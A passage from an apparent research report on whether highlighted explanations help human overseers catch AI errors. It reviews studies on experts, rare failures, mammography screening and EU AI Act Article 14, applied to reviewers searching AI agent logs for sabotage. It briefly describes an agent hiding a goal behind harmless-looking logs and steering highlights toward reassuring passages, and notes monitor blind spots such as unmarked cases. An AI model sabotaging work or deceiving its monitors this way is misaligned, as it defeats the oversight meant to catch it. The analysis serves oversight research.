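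Attributions have a better record of helping people answer questions about the model than questions about the text. In Müller's review, heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to discover that a classifier relied on something it shouldn't. AI developers said in interviews that heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using, though some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few examples. An overseer who suspects a hidden goal is also investigating the model, so studies that used hotel reviews may understate how much highlights could help.

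A hidden goal is much harder to find than a classifier's reliance on snow or a hospital tag. A heatmap can highlight a tag because the tag occupies one part of the image. A goal may show only in a pattern across many actions that each look harmless alone, or in something the agent failed to do, which leaves nothing to highlight. An agent that conceals its goal will also write a log that looks harmless. If the highlights depend on the agent's own account, they may direct the overseer to the passages that make the agent look trustworthy. Tools that read a model's internal activity might avoid this problem, although in the CHIVE experiments they did not help AI predictors work out what had caused a model's behaviour.

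All of this is hard to test without an answer key. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that over-reliance is harder to detect where there is no clear standard for a correct answer. If nobody knows which logs contain sabotage, a company can't calculate how often its reviewers miss it, and the reviewers never learn which of their judgements were wrong. Researchers can plant sabotage, as Queen and colleagues planted errors in a scientific paper, but this only measures how well people find the kinds of sabotage the researchers thought of.

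Overseers also do more than judge finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. Highlights on a log could help only with watching and reviewing. Some developers found reviewing so difficult that they treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Overseers could easily come to treat a log with no highlights the same way.

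Because the second premise fails, highlights look more promising for finding a suspicious action in a long record, especially if an independent check places the marks. But they look less promising for deciding whether that action was deceptive, because the judgement is harder than in the experiments and the marks may come from an account designed to mislead.

### Experts, training and incentives

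Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers with little knowledge of the subject and a few cents at stake. Professional overseers should know more and have more at stake, but there is little evidence on what difference this makes. In Müller's review, about 9% of the studies used experts in the subject and 6% used experts in AI. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did, but that result concerns AI help in general, not explanations.

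In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients needed to see a glaucoma specialist. An AI system gave recommendations that were right in 80% of the cases. Some came with the three factors that had counted most towards them, which is close to highlighting, and others with a full table of scores. The optometrists were right 50.8% of the time alone and 59.9% of the time with the AI, well below the AI's own accuracy. They agreed with the AI at least 76% of the time, and explanations did not change how often they agreed.

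When the optometrists disagreed with the AI, they moved further from its recommendation if it came without an explanation. The explanations may have kept their answers closer to the AI's without making them better at judging its recommendations. But each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per condition, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether explanations helped them catch errors.

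Two other studies of medical staff are more encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists identified lung lesions more precisely with explainable AI than with an AI that gave no explanation. Visual marks suit this task because they can show a radiologist where to look for a lesion. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with an AI's advice. Written explanations caused significant over-reliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it. How useful either type of explanation was depended on whether it was factually correct and whether its quality matched that of the advice. If wrong advice comes with a visibly bad explanation, an expert can treat the explanation as a warning.

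But experts did not always benefit. Müller found that heatmaps usually did not help medical specialists classify images, and they did not help experts find mines in sonar images either. The professional moderators and translators in the text experiments worked somewhat faster or caught a few more planted errors, but did not become much more accurate overall. Skilled people also rely too much on language models outside experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a model had invented.

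Training seems more promising when it includes highlights. In Müller's review, heatmaps consistently helped people learn to tell apart similar categories, such as closely related species. Learners saw the heatmaps as feedback during practice, then did better on new images without them. A company could train overseers this way on past incidents with known causes. The text experiments are less encouraging, since people learned little from highlights during practice about how a classifier would label the next review.

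Incentives probably matter too. In the maze experiments, higher pay made people rely less on wrong answers, and an overseer whose mistake could lose a company its data has far more reason to check than those participants did. But overseers also have deadlines, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

A more serious difference is that an overseer may know less about the task than the AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for two tasks:

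| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI at identifying birds also seem to have known when to overrule it. People judging hotel reviews did not seem to know when to overrule the AI, and their involvement lowered accuracy. The same pattern held across the 106 experiments, where people and AI together performed 0.46 better than the stronger of the two alone when that was the people, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI.

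Highlights therefore look moderately more useful than the crowd-worker studies suggest when the reviewers are specialists doing routine work they understand well. They look no more useful, and perhaps less, when the AI's work is beyond its overseers, because people then have little knowledge of their own to check a persuasive highlight against.

### When failures are rare

Experiments usually contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Half of the outputs were wrong in many of them, and even the optometrists saw one wrong recommendation in five. Researchers have a good practical reason for this, because studying rare errors takes many more reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the missed-error rate from 45% to 30%, they need about 160 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. That takes 320 reviews per group if half of the outputs are wrong, but 16,000 if one in a hundred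 is wrong.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Something similar happens when people supervise machines. In the flight simulation described in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people who had other tasks to do were much worse at noticing an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

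Highlights can help more when the problem is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 agent logs contain sabotage, and that a monitoring system marks suspicious passages in nine of those 10 and in 5% of the honest logs. Reviewers who read only the marked logs would read about 5,000 and have a chance to catch nine cases. If they instead read 5,000 logs at random, they would come across half a case on average.

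Only about one in 560 marked logs contains sabotage, so a reviewer may go weeks without seeing a meaningful mark and will probably start to dismiss them. The tenth case has no marks, and a reviewer who has come to rely on them is unlikely to look for it. Müller reports both problems from older research on visual inspection, in which people missed targets that the system had not marked and reported targets that weren't there because it had marked the wrong place.

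False alarms are especially important when almost every case is normal. In one medical study in Müller's review, heatmaps made doctors more accurate when the patient had the disease, but led them to diagnose disease in normal images when the patient was healthy. Such a tool could show an overall benefit in an experiment with many sick patients, but it would mostly do harm in a screening clinic, where nearly everyone is healthy.

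Breast cancer screening is the best real-world test of marks on rare targets. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, analysed more than 600,000 screening X-rays from American clinics. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the detection software's marks and 87.3% without them, and found about four cancers per 1,000 women either way. The clinics did not assign the software at random, and current software is much better. Still, the marks brought no visible benefit, even though the readers were experienced and the software was designed to mark these small targets.

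Warnings may also work less well when targets are rare, as Kunar and Watson found with their stronger warning to ignore the software's boxes. Training with more frequent targets might work better, since Wolfe and colleagues found in a later study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback improved people's later search for rare ones. For AI oversight, that would mean regularly slipping known cases of sabotage into the reviewers' work, which would also let the company estimate how often reviewers miss sabotage.

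When failures are rare, highlights therefore look more useful for choosing which records to read, but less useful for judging whether a particular record is safe. Overall accuracy becomes almost useless as a measure, because a reviewer who approved all 100,000 logs unread would be 99.99% accurate. It can even improve when people catch fewer errors. The links between questions and answers studied by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues would raise accuracy once more than about 75% of answers are correct, even though they led people to miss more of the wrong ones.

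### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

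Two of the requirements are directly relevant to highlights. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Highlights are an interpretation tool, but the Act does not specifically require them, and providing them would not by itself make oversight effective.

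The two requirements can conflict, because highlights that a provider adds to help people interpret the output might make them accept more wrong outputs. Awareness alone is unlikely to prevent this, since a mild warning about misleading boxes had no effect on Kunar and Watson's volunteers. Article 14 sets no maximum missed-error rate and no method for showing that oversight works. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for assuming that oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. A sensible provider would test reviewers with and without the highlights, using cases with known errors that occur about as rarely as in real use.

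These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A coding agent that an AI company uses internally would usually not count as high-risk, so Article 14 has little bearing on the search for sabotage in its logs.
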